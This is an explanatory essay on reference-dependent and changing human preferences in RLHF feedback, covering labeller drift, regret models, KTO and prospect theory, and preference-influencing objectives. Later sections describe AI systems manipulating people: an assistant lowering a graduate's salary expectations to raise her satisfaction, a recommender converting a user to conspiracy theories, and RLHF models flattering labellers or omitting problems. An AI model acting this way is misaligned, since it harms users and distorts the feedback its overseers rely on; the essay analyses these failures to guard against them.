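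In the most extreme case, the labeller's range adapts completely to the two responses being compared. The better one then always scores 1 and the worse one 0, so the labeller would prefer the better one 73 per cent of the time however large the gap was. Real labellers seem to retain some information about the size of the gap. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of language-model responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. Their choices were more consistent when they had first called a response "much better" than when they had called it "slightly better".

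### When the reference comes back

Many systems also collect ratings, or a thumbs up or down, on single responses. There is no second response to subtract, so m stays in the label. If s is 1, a response worth 3 feels like +1 to someone whose reference is 2 and −1 to someone whose reference is 4. If the chance of a thumbs up is a logistic function of this feeling, the first person gives a thumbs up 73 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent.

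The error averages out if the reference varies at random, but not if it follows the quality of the system. Suppose a chatbot's typical answer improves from 2 to 5 over a year, and its users come to expect 5. Typical answers get a thumbs up half the time both at the start and at the end of the year. A learner that pools the two periods will score the old answers as highly as the new ones, although today's users would approve of an old answer only 5 per cent of the time. The company could discover this by mixing some old answers into the current ones. As with happiness ratings, the approval rates alone cannot show whether users' feelings or their standards have changed.

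Loss aversion brings the reference back even in comparisons. Suppose s is 1 again, but anything below the reference counts double. The true gap between the two responses is 2 in every row of this table:

| Worth relative to the reference | Felt gap | Preference for the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 and −1 | 3 | 95% |
| −1 and −3 | 4 | 98% |

A learner that assumes a plain Bradley–Terry model will infer that the choice between two disappointing responses matters twice as much as the choice between two pleasing ones. It cannot identify the cause from these percentages, because a labeller with no loss aversion and an s of 0.5 would also choose the better response 98 per cent of the time. Separating the two explanations requires information about what the labeller expected.

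### Praise for improvement

The best early evidence of a moving reference comes from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), in which online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the worker gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels that ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The experimenters told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and scripted its first two runs to match. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a long route, and a good dog took the shortest safe route.

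On the third run, every dog took the long safe route. Workers gave the first step on this route an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. They therefore praised the step when it was an improvement and criticized it otherwise. Fatigue cannot explain this result, because the groups differed only in how the dog had behaved before. It could explain what earlier researchers had noticed, which is that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves.

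MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback approximates the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the learner usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the value of taking action a in situation s and then carrying on as usual, and V is the value of the learner's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions have values of 1, 2 and 3. The second action has an advantage of about 1 for a learner that almost always picks the first, but about −1 for a learner that almost always picks the third. If a learner's value estimates are correct, its average temporal-difference error after an action equals the advantage of that action. A trainer who gave the advantage as feedback would therefore supply much the same signal that many dopamine neurons appear to carry.

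The experiment only partly fits this proposal. An alright dog that repeats its alright behaviour has an advantage of zero, yet it got the lowest average score, though not significantly lower than the good dog's. Workers seem to have compared the dog with both its past behaviour and the behaviour they wanted. They may also have praised the bad dog's improvement deliberately, to teach it, without feeling any more pleased. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies in which people changed their answers, sometimes against their own judgement, because they believed the answers would train a machine.

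Relative feedback, whatever its cause, is a problem only for a learner that treats it as absolute. As a dog masters a step, the step's advantage falls towards zero and the praise fades. A learner that takes praise as the worth of the step will conclude that the step is now worthless and may unlearn it. MacGlashan and colleagues instead built an algorithm, COACH, that uses the trainer's feedback where a standard algorithm would use its temporal-difference error, so fading praise means that the behaviour needs no more adjustment. They used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) reports that COACH could still settle on poor behaviour, and proves that a modified version converges whether people's feedback expresses reward, advantage or the correct action.

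### Regret instead of summed reward

A related question arises when people compare two stretches of behaviour, such as two short clips of a delivery van. The usual assumption is that they prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning the amount by which it falls short of the best possible driving. When actions have predictable results,

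regret = V\*(start) − (reward during the clip + V\*(end))

where V\* is the value of a position to a perfect driver. Suppose each step costs 1 and a van starts six steps from its destination, a position worth −6. After two steps in the right direction, it has paid 2 and still has four steps to go, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. After two steps in the wrong direction, its regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. Both vans have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split between the clips. The regret model predicts that 98 per cent of choices will favour the van that got closer.

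To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. They then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people, each between a pair of clips. The regret model predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for total reward. That is an improvement, but both models left most of the variation unexplained. When there were few preferences to learn from, reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the total-reward model. With large datasets, both models led to near-optimal driving.

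This result is weaker evidence for a reference point than it might seem. If two clips begin in the same place, V\*(start) cancels, as m did, and the regret model differs from the usual one only by including the value of where each van ends up. The main test combined the start and end values, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from comparing the driving with perfect driving and how much came from people looking ahead.

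The regret model does have an advantage when luck is involved. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The risky action is better on average, but if the prize were 9, it would be worse. Someone who ranks the results without error puts the win first, the safe result second and the loss third in both cases, so we can't tell from the ranking whether the risk is worth taking. Someone who judges the decisions prefers the risky action when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and the safe action when the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, preferences based on regret are always enough to find the best behaviour, while preferences based on total reward sometimes are not.

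*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) shows that if people judge by regret but engineers assume they judge by total reward, the fitted function approximates each action's advantage instead of its reward. An action's advantage is its value relative to the best one available, so the best action in any situation scores 0 and all worse actions score less. A system that treats these scores as rewards will therefore still choose the best actions. This may explain why RLHF works well even if its model of people is wrong.

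Comparisons leave a constant in the scores undetermined, and the mistake can do damage when that constant is wrong. In the example with the two vans, a step towards the destination should score 0 and a step away from it −2. If every score is 1.5 too high, these steps score 1.5 and −0.5, so a van that drives back and forth gains 1 point every two steps and scores higher by never arriving. A system that picks the highest-scoring action at each step is unaffected, because the same error applies to every action. The two uses of the scores led to different performance in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs.

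The 2023 paper also reinterprets how engineers trained early chatbots. They fitted a score to each response and then trained the model as if the conversation ended there, ignoring anything the user might say next. If labellers had already taken the rest of the conversation into account, the score measured the response's advantage, and ignoring later turns lost nothing. But most RLHF data for language models concern a single response, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between the reward and regret models of preference then largely disappear, because with the same prompt and no later turns, the response with less regret is the one with more reward.

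The standard people judge by also depends on how researchers ask. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed each clip's regret or total reward, or trained people to judge by one of them, people's preferences moved close to what the chosen model predicts. Rewording the question had a less reliable effect. In a follow-up, people were trained in one game and tested in another, and the training for one of the models had no effect in the second game, perhaps because the task was too tiring. A preference that fits the regret model may therefore reflect the instructions as well as how the person naturally judges.

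In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models that reason over many steps. They argue that people judge an unfinished solution by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. Their method, RePO, adds a term to direct preference optimisation that measures how far the rest of the response departs from what the best model would write. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses, a small Qwen model trained with RePO won 55 per cent of comparisons after a correction for length, against 33 per cent with direct preference optimisation and 52 per cent with KTO, a method based on prospect theory. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, KTO did better than RePO, with 64 per cent to RePO's 60.

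These results support RePO as a training method, but they are not evidence about human raters. Kim and colleagues built one synthetic dataset from the outputs of four Qwen models and another by pairing correct solutions to mathematics problems with incorrect ones. No human judged the solutions in the second dataset, so RePO's success there cannot be due to a better account of human judgement.

### Limited attention

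A labeller's scale can also change for reasons other than adaptation. A fluent answer may contain a subtle error that takes ten minutes to find, and a labeller with one minute may choose almost at random. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this by multiplying the true gap by the labeller's attention, which plays the same role as 1/s, and adding a default preference for features such as a familiar format. A split near 50–50 can then mean that two responses are equally good, or that one is much better for a reason few labellers notice.

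More labels of the same kind cannot separate these cases, because the labels depend only on the product of gap and attention. Lower attention also makes each label less informative, so when gaps are small, a learner needs about 16 times as many labels to find out which response is better if attention falls to a quarter.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most labellers prefer the better response in every pair. Suppose response A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and labellers compare each pair equally often. They prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent of the time because C's flaws are hard to see next to A, and B to C 88 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model ranks the responses by the sum of their win rates. B scores 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 and A scores 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20, so the model puts B first, although most labellers prefer A to B.

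Such data can be detected because Bradley–Terry gaps have to add up. In the example, the gap between A and B is 0.4 and the gap between B and C is 2, so labellers should prefer A to C 92 per cent of the time. Xing looked for such mismatches in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. About 4.2 per cent of the variation in the models' winning margins did not fit any set of scores, whereas chance alone would produce an average of 2.5 per cent. The excess is probably real, but it is small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. It could also come from pooling voters who want different things.

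### What response times add

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better, so their response times may indicate how much better it is. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, while the response time gave a little. People also varied sixfold in how strongly their choices responded to the same difference. However, the task tested eyesight, and the right answer did not depend on anyone's preferences.

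Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used response times to help a model adapt to new people. Their model takes a few of a person's comparisons as part of its input and predicts that person's next choice without retraining. They prove that such a model, if given only comparisons, can keep making errors about some people no matter how many examples it gets.

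Choices saturate as preferences get stronger. Suppose a labeller cares about one feature with weight w, and two responses differ by 1 on that feature. If choosing the response with more of the feature counts as 1 and choosing the other counts as −1, the labeller's average choice is 0.46 when w is 1 and 0.96 when w is 4, so quadrupling the weight only about doubles the average. The model in the proof multiplies these averages by fixed numbers, so it cannot correct for saturation for every labeller. But in a standard theory of decision-making, evidence builds up noisily at a rate equal to the felt gap until it reaches a threshold. Under that theory, dividing the average choice by the average response time gives 2 for the first weight and 8 for the second, which is the correct ratio.

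Sun and colleagues' impossibility theorem for adaptation from binary choices covers only a one-layer model with a simplified form of attention, although they call the impossibility fundamental. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit can recover the weight from enough noisy choices, if people choose as the model assumes. Adding response times still improves accuracy considerably. In simulations, they raised a small GPT-2 model's accuracy on people unlike those in its training data from 69 to 88 per cent, though the simulated times followed the theory exactly, which favoured the method. In a more realistic test, which used 42 people's choices between pairs of food gambles, accuracy rose from 63 to 71 per cent with 16 examples from each new group.

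Response times can solve only part of the problem with s. In the same theory, a labeller who feels a gap of 2 but settles for a quarter of the usual evidence prefers the better response 62 per cent of the time, as often as a careful labeller who feels a gap of 0.5. The hasty labeller decides 16 times as fast, so engineers can easily tell the two apart by their response times. But if a widely varying batch has shrunk the felt gap from 2 to 0.5, both the choices and the times will match those of someone comparing two nearly equal responses. To detect this rescaling, engineers would need to show people the same pair in different batches. They would also have to allow for reading time, which can hide a difference of a second when the responses are long.

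### Evidence of drift and contrast

This matters in practice only if labellers' references and scales move while they work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* calculates what a consistent shift would do. Suppose labellers make 20 per cent of their judgements under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a comforting response. An even split then becomes 53 per cent in favour of the comforting response, and the reward model scores that response 0.12 higher. With a penalty weight of 0.1 in the last step of training, this small difference multiplies the response's odds by 3.3. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the bias.

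The figures in this calculation are illustrative. The paper presents the shift as a hypothesis and acknowledges that most evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who work under similar conditions but do a different job. Public datasets seldom record how long a labeller had been working or what they had just read, so outsiders can rarely check whether the shift occurs.

There is little direct evidence about people who label language-model outputs, but there is good evidence that their judgements are unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored out of 100, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of pairs. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A moving reference point could produce such scores, but so could carelessness or having no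 real opinion about a greeting. The analysis sorted the inconsistent cases by content, so it does not show whether a score fell after the person had seen something better.

In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, the same paper found that those who rated similar requests less consistently also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Averaging everyone's ratings therefore does not cancel the inconsistency. But this is a difference between people, so it does not show drift, which is a change within one person.

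A related labelling task gives a clearer example of a moving standard. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked sentences from research papers as annoying or not. Each had 80 hidden repeats, and they gave the same label 61 and 67 times. One of them marked 5.6 per cent of sentences from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10 per cent in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch, so this looks more like a change of standard between days than gradual fatigue. The sentences came in random order, so the change affected all groups alike, and comparisons between groups were more reliable than the overall rate.

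None of these studies tests for a contrast effect, in which a good response makes the next one look worse. An AI company could test for it cheaply by showing the same set of responses to two groups of labellers, one that has just seen a run of excellent responses and one that has just seen a run of poor ones. If only the labellers' reference point moves, the first group should give lower ratings to single responses, but both groups should have the same preferences between pairs. If the preferences differ too, the labellers' scales have moved or they are weighing losses more heavily than gains, and the company needs to correct its comparisons as well as its ratings.

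## Reward models with reference points and changing preferences

When labellers' judgements depend on a moving reference point, engineers can try to collect labels that fit the standard reward model, or they can change the model. Several groups have changed the model, mostly by borrowing formulas from prospect theory or by modelling preferences as changing over time.

### Prospect theory as a training objective

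The best-known attempt is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*. It needs only a thumbs up or down on single responses, which is cheaper to collect than comparisons. For each response, KTO calculates

r = log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

so r is positive if training has made the response more likely. The response then has the value

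v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if people approved of it

v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if people disapproved of it

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. Training raises the average v. The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over the responses that the model in training would itself write. Suppose β and both λs are 1, and an approved response is now 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start, so that r is 2. Its value is 0.82 if z₀ is 0.5, but only 0.5 if z₀ has risen to 2.

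This reference point, z₀, measures how far the model has moved from where it started. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify it by assuming that people judge a response against everything the model could have written. But z₀ contains no information about what any labeller expected, so it is the same whether a labeller has just read ten excellent responses or ten poor ones.

The rest of the formula also differs from Tversky and Kahneman's. Their value function has no ceiling, whereas v can never exceed λ. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the original power function, which made training numerically unstable, with a logistic one, so the ceiling is a convenience and not a finding about people. By default both λs are 1, which means no loss aversion. Halving λ_D, so that disapproval counted twice as much as approval, lowered one model's score from 53.5 to 47 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics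 problems, and from 52.6 to 30.5 per cent on a broader reasoning test.

With the default settings, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation (DPO) on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K it scored 53.5 per cent to DPO's 40, and removing z₀ lowered its score by 4 points. The GSM8K result does not show that KTO works because people judge responses against a reference point, since the answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong whatever the reader expected. Ethayarajh and colleagues also offer an explanation that does not depend on the shape of people's values. Because v flattens out at both ends, responses with an extreme r barely affect training, so KTO learns little from the mislabelled responses among them.

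The training data could not have shown where people's reference points were. Most of it consisted of comparisons, and Ethayarajh and colleagues counted every preferred response as approved and every rejected one as disapproved, even though a labeller might have liked both. They also prove that comparisons fit many sets of values equally well. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the Bradley–Terry prediction unchanged, but it can turn a loss into a gain.

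More recent comparisons show no clear advantage for KTO over DPO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested KTO and 18 other alternatives to DPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training it five times with each. None was significantly better than DPO on GSM8K after a correction for the number of tests. In a separate comparison, KTO scored 51 per cent and DPO 49 per cent at that size, but with 7 billion parameters KTO scored 80 per cent and DPO 84 per cent. Li estimates that the choice of loss function makes a difference of about 1 percentage point and model size about 50.

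Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, with another language model as the judge. When the first stage of training used only Reddit summaries, one model's summaries beat the human-written ones 51 per cent of the time with KTO and 38 per cent with DPO. When the first stage also included news summaries, KTO won 55 per cent of the time and DPO 68.5 per cent. A model that imitated AI-written news summaries, with no preference objective, won 83 per cent of the time. If the ranking of two objectives depends this much on the size of the model and the first stage of training, it is poor evidence about the shape of human values.

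KTO also leaves out prospect theory's account of how people distort probabilities. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds it back. In its example, someone offered a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of $50 and a 20 per cent chance of $100 might treat the chances as 50 and 30 per cent, because people give too much weight to extreme outcomes. The paper uses this distortion to explain why models usually learn more from responses they have just written than from a fixed collection. Liu and colleagues changed DPO, KTO and a third method to imitate the distortion, and the changed versions did as well with a fixed collection as the originals did with fresh responses.

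This is a useful engineering result, but Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of a model's responses as they distort the probabilities of winning money, which nobody measured. The change also helped with mathematical reasoning, where it let engineers collect fresh responses up to 64 times less often without losing performance. A program can check mathematical answers, so no human perception of probability was involved. To test whether people's values have the shape that prospect theory describes, researchers would have to measure what labellers expect and then predict their new choices.

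### Correcting a bias or copying it

KTO builds its model of human psychology into the training objective, so training maximises the value function v. A learner can also use such a model to interpret people's choices, and then pursue what they would want without the distortion the model describes.

To see the difference, suppose a person is choosing routes for a delivery robot. The short route carries a 1 per cent risk of bumping into someone, and the person can avoid the risk with a detour. The person thinks a collision is as bad as 17.6 minutes of delay, but treats a 1 per cent risk as if it were 5.7 per cent and a 20 per cent risk as if it were 25 per cent. (These figures come from a standard formula for distorted probabilities, with a parameter that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for losses.) The person will therefore accept a detour of up to 0.057 × 17.6 = 1 minute to avoid the 1 per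 cent risk. Three learners could draw different conclusions from this choice:

| Learner | Inferred cost of a collision | Longest detour to avoid a 1% risk | Longest detour to avoid a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes no distortion | 100 minutes | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
| Models the distortion and copies it | 17.6 minutes | 1 minute | 4.4 minutes |
| Models the distortion and corrects it | 17.6 minutes | 0.2 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

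The first learner mistakes an exaggerated risk for an exaggerated harm, so it takes absurd detours when the risk is larger. The other two assign the same harm to a collision, but the copying learner acts as the person would, while the correcting learner acts as the person would if they weighed the risk accurately. Correction seems right if the person would change their mind after seeing the figures, and copying seems right if they understand the figures and still want the extra caution.

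Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, built a learner that estimates this kind of distortion. It assumes that the value of an action A is

V(A) = Σ πᵢ v(uᵢ − reference point)

where uᵢ is the worth of each possible outcome, πᵢ is its distorted probability and v is the prospect-theory value function. The learner then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between two actions' values, and estimates what the rater cares about along with the shape of v and the distortion. This requires comparisons between actions with uncertain outcomes, whereas most preference data compare two finished texts or recordings.

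Tung and colleagues tested the learner in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians, with simulated raters. When the raters followed prospect theory, the learner chose much better actions than one that assumed expected utility. When the raters maximised expected utility, the expected-utility learner did better because it had fewer parameters to estimate. The results show that a learner benefits from the correct model of its raters, but they don't show which model is correct for people, because all the raters were simulated.

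The experiment's measure of success also favours copying the rater. Tung and colleagues compared the learner's action with the one the simulated rater would have chosen, so a learner that corrected the rater's distortion would have scored lower whenever its choice differed from the rater's. Separating what people value from how they treat risk makes correction possible, but an engineer still has to decide which part is the mistake.

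*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) shows that choices resembling loss aversion can come from ordinary reward maximisation when a failure would be permanent. For example, a market trader who needs their only £100 to buy tomorrow's stock might refuse an even chance of winning £150 or losing £100. If losing would close a stall that earns thousands of pounds a year, refusing is the right choice even for someone who values every pound equally. A learner that saw only the bet might infer loss aversion, correct for it and accept such bets for the trader, risking the stall. The paper does not argue that human loss aversion is optimal in general.

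*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests a rule for what a reward model should learn when labels vary. If someone chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts because different considerations come to mind, the model can reasonably learn a weak preference for A. If the choice depends on the wording or on which response came first, the model should not learn it. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing why the labels vary. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that any list of known biases may omit important ones, and that a machine cannot safely learn the missing ones from behaviour alone, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

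### Preferences that change over time

The models so far let a person's reference point or treatment of risk affect their choices, but what the person values stays fixed. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, instead let tastes change in response to what a recommendation system shows. They describe a user's tastes as a list of numbers, p, and each item as a list, q, with one number for each feature of the content. The user's rating is the sum of the products of these numbers, plus noise. After each recommendation, the tastes change according to rules such as:

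Mere exposure: p ← p + γ(q − p)

Hedonic adaptation: p ← p + γ(baseline − p)

The rate γ is between 0 and 1. Under the first rule, users come to like whatever they see often. Under the second, their tastes drift back to a fixed baseline. A third rule, for operant conditioning, resembles learning from prediction errors. Users' tastes move towards an item they enjoyed more than recent ones and away from an item they enjoyed less.

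Suppose a listener's taste for jazz has a baseline of 2, and a good concert has raised it to 10. If γ is 0.1, hedonic adaptation lowers it to 9.2 after one step and to about 5.8 after seven, whatever the system plays. The evidence for this rule is fairly weak. Curmei and colleagues cite studies in which students' happiness with a sticker fell by 4.5 points out of 100 in three days, and happiness with a song fell by 15 points between its tenth second and the end of its first minute. These are short-lived changes in feeling, which need not change what people want.

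Curmei and colleagues prove that tastes stay bounded under any mixture of the three rules. Each update moves tastes part of the way towards an item, its opposite or the baseline, so they never end up further from zero than the most distant of these points or the starting point. Some earlier models implied, implausibly, that recommendations would make people's interests grow without limit. The proof doesn't bound utility, so a listener with a taste of 2 for jazz would still rate an item with ten times as much jazz ten times as highly. The bound on tastes also follows from the rules that Curmei and colleagues chose, so it is not evidence that people's actual tastes or utility are bounded.

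The models are more useful as a warning about how companies measure success. In one simulation, a system recommended only items in the direction the user's tastes had just moved. It did worse than a standard system when tastes were fixed, but when exposure changed tastes, it scored higher on both engagement and variety because it kept pushing users from one interest to the next. A company that tracked only those two measures would have thought the service had improved. Curmei and colleagues did not test any of this on real users. A company would need repeated ratings from the same people and a record of everything they had seen to fit such a model.

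People's choices can also change because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees what such a person chooses but not how much they enjoy it. The person's true reward function is fixed, and they learn it by trying things.

What the observer can infer depends on how the person learns. If the observer knows only that the person's choices become, on average, as good as always choosing the best option, the observer can identify that option but not how much better it is than the rest. Someone who watches only thrillers might like comedies almost as much or might hate them, and the viewing record would be the same.

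An observer can learn more if the person still occasionally chooses worse options, picking each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its estimated reward. Suppose someone settles into watching thrillers 70 per cent of the time, comedies 20 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent. An observer can infer that thrillers are worth log(70/20) = 1.25 more than comedies, and comedies 0.69 more than documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero as the viewer's estimates improve, despite the viewer's early mistakes. The observer has to know how consistently the viewer chooses, and the results are purely theoretical.

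Someone who moved from comedies to thrillers over a year may have discovered a taste they already had, or acquired one from a system that kept recommending thrillers, and the same viewing history can fit both accounts. A company could investigate by randomly varying its recommendations and checking whether people's later tastes depend on what it showed them.

### Raising satisfaction by lowering expectations

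A system that can change people's expectations may do harm even if its model of their feelings is accurate. Suppose satisfaction is the outcome minus the expectation, and engineers train a job-search assistant to maximise it. A graduate expects to earn £30,000 a year, and the assistant has two plans:

| Plan | Salary | Expected salary | Satisfaction (in thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search hard for a better job | £32,000 | £30,000 | 2 |
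| Talk down her prospects, then offer a worse job | £27,000 | £22,000 | 5 |

The second plan scores higher although it leaves her £5,000 a year worse off. She might sincerely give the assistant five stars, so checking her rating for honesty would not reveal the problem. If she saw both offers, she would choose the higher salary because she would judge them against the same reference point, but under the second plan she never sees the better offer.

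It helps to include the outcome itself in the objective, as Kőszegi and Rabin's theory does. The first plan then scores 32 + 2 = 34 and the second 27 + 5 = 32. But if the assistant could convince her to expect only £15,000, the second plan would score 27 + 12 = 39. As long as the objective gives any weight to beating expectations, a system that can lower them enough will gain by doing so.

Engineers could instead measure every outcome against the £30,000 she would have expected without the assistant. The plans then score 2 and −3, and the ranking depends only on the salary. This removes the reward for talking down her prospects, but even an honest adviser sometimes has to lower people's expectations. If £30,000 was unrealistic, she needs to know that before she turns down a good offer. The objective would have to distinguish accurate information from manipulation, and a formula that includes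 only outcomes and expectations cannot do that.

### Which preferences an AI system should serve

The same problem arises when a system can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes it with a reward function R_θ that depends on θ, the person's current state of mind. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so an action can be good according to one θ and bad according to another.

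In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob would hate them, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further one at 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, three conspiracy theories in a row score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that adds up Bob's evaluations at each moment will convert him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including these five:

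| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts Bob if it has more than two steps. |
| The person at the end | The system converts Bob even if it has only one step. |
| The person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, even if he later changes his mind. |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system cannot help people develop better preferences than they would have formed anyway. |
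| Every state of mind the person could reach | The system acts only if all of them consider this at least as good as inaction, so it often does nothing. |

Serving a person's initial preferences can push them away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep encouraging him, even while he rated each day at −10.

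A shorter planning horizon rules out some kinds of manipulation because the system has less time to benefit from changing someone. It still allows clickbait, which attracts attention immediately but reduces trust later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small, but they are enough to show that none of the eight is safe in every situation.

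Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to optimizing for the preferences a person has at the end of an interaction, because labellers judge a response after reading it. A model can then score well by changing the labeller's judgement, for instance by flattering them, sounding confident or leaving out a problem. The comparison is loose, since most labellers judge one short exchange, and they also list RLHF among the objectives that cover only one step ahead. It still explains how a model can learn to flatter even when labellers give their honest judgement.

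Later work has mostly accepted the problem but disagreed about what to do. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system closely tied to a user's past preferences will gradually stop fitting the user and the society around them. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems will unavoidably have some influence on people's preferences, so designers should aim to govern how those preferences change. They want the changes to be coherent, based on accurate beliefs, free of manipulation and endorsed by people on reflection. These standards are reasonable, but a training objective would need a way to measure each of them.

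### Preferences that shrink to fit hardship

Human preferences can also adjust to bad circumstances without any AI system. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed *adaptive preferences*, which change to match what is possible, as when the fox in the fable decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want very little, so whether their wishes are satisfied is a bad measure of how well their lives are going.

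Suppose a woman grew up in a village where girls leave school at ten, and she tells an AI assistant that she doesn't want to study. The cook who lost her sense of smell still wanted it back after her happiness had recovered, but this woman reports no unfulfilled wish. Her ratings, comparisons and choices might all agree, so a learner that looked for inconsistencies would find none. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives adaptive preferences as a reason not to align AI systems with the preferences people reveal through their behaviour, because the data may reflect entrenched discrimination.

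Adaptation isn't always a mistake, though. A dancer who gives up hope of a professional career at 40 and comes to love teaching has also fitted her wishes to what is possible. Elster distinguished between people who deliberately reshape their desires and people whose desires change without their noticing. That distinction helps separate the dancer from the fox, but a machine given only the final preference has no record of how that preference formed.

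Serving present preferences respects what the graduate and the woman in the village say now, and avoids presuming to tell them what they really want. But it leaves the woman in the hardship that shaped her preferences, and it rewards the assistant for lowering the graduate's hopes. Serving past preferences protects the graduate, who expected £30,000 before the assistant intervened, but does nothing for the woman if she has never wanted anything else.

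A third answer is to serve informed or reflective preferences, what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. The graduate would reject the assistant's plan after seeing real salary figures, and the woman might want to study after meeting women who had. This seems the best of the three, but someone has to choose which facts and experiences count, and the experiences can change the person. If the woman tried a year of classes and then wanted to continue, she might have discovered what she had always wanted, or the classes might have given her a new wish.

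Sen's own answer was to look at what people are able to do and be, as well as what they want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems that shape preferences. It warns that an AI assistant could faithfully pursue a person's stated goal while gradually reducing their ability to revise it. On this view, designers should ask whether the woman could enrol if she changed her mind. They can check that without deciding what she really prefers, although they would still have to decide which abilities matter most.

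*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant, and would treat the user's preferences as important information instead of a quantity to maximise. A good careers adviser would give the graduate honest salary figures whether or not they pleased her. The adviser would also tell the woman about an evening course, answer her questions and accept her decision if she declined.

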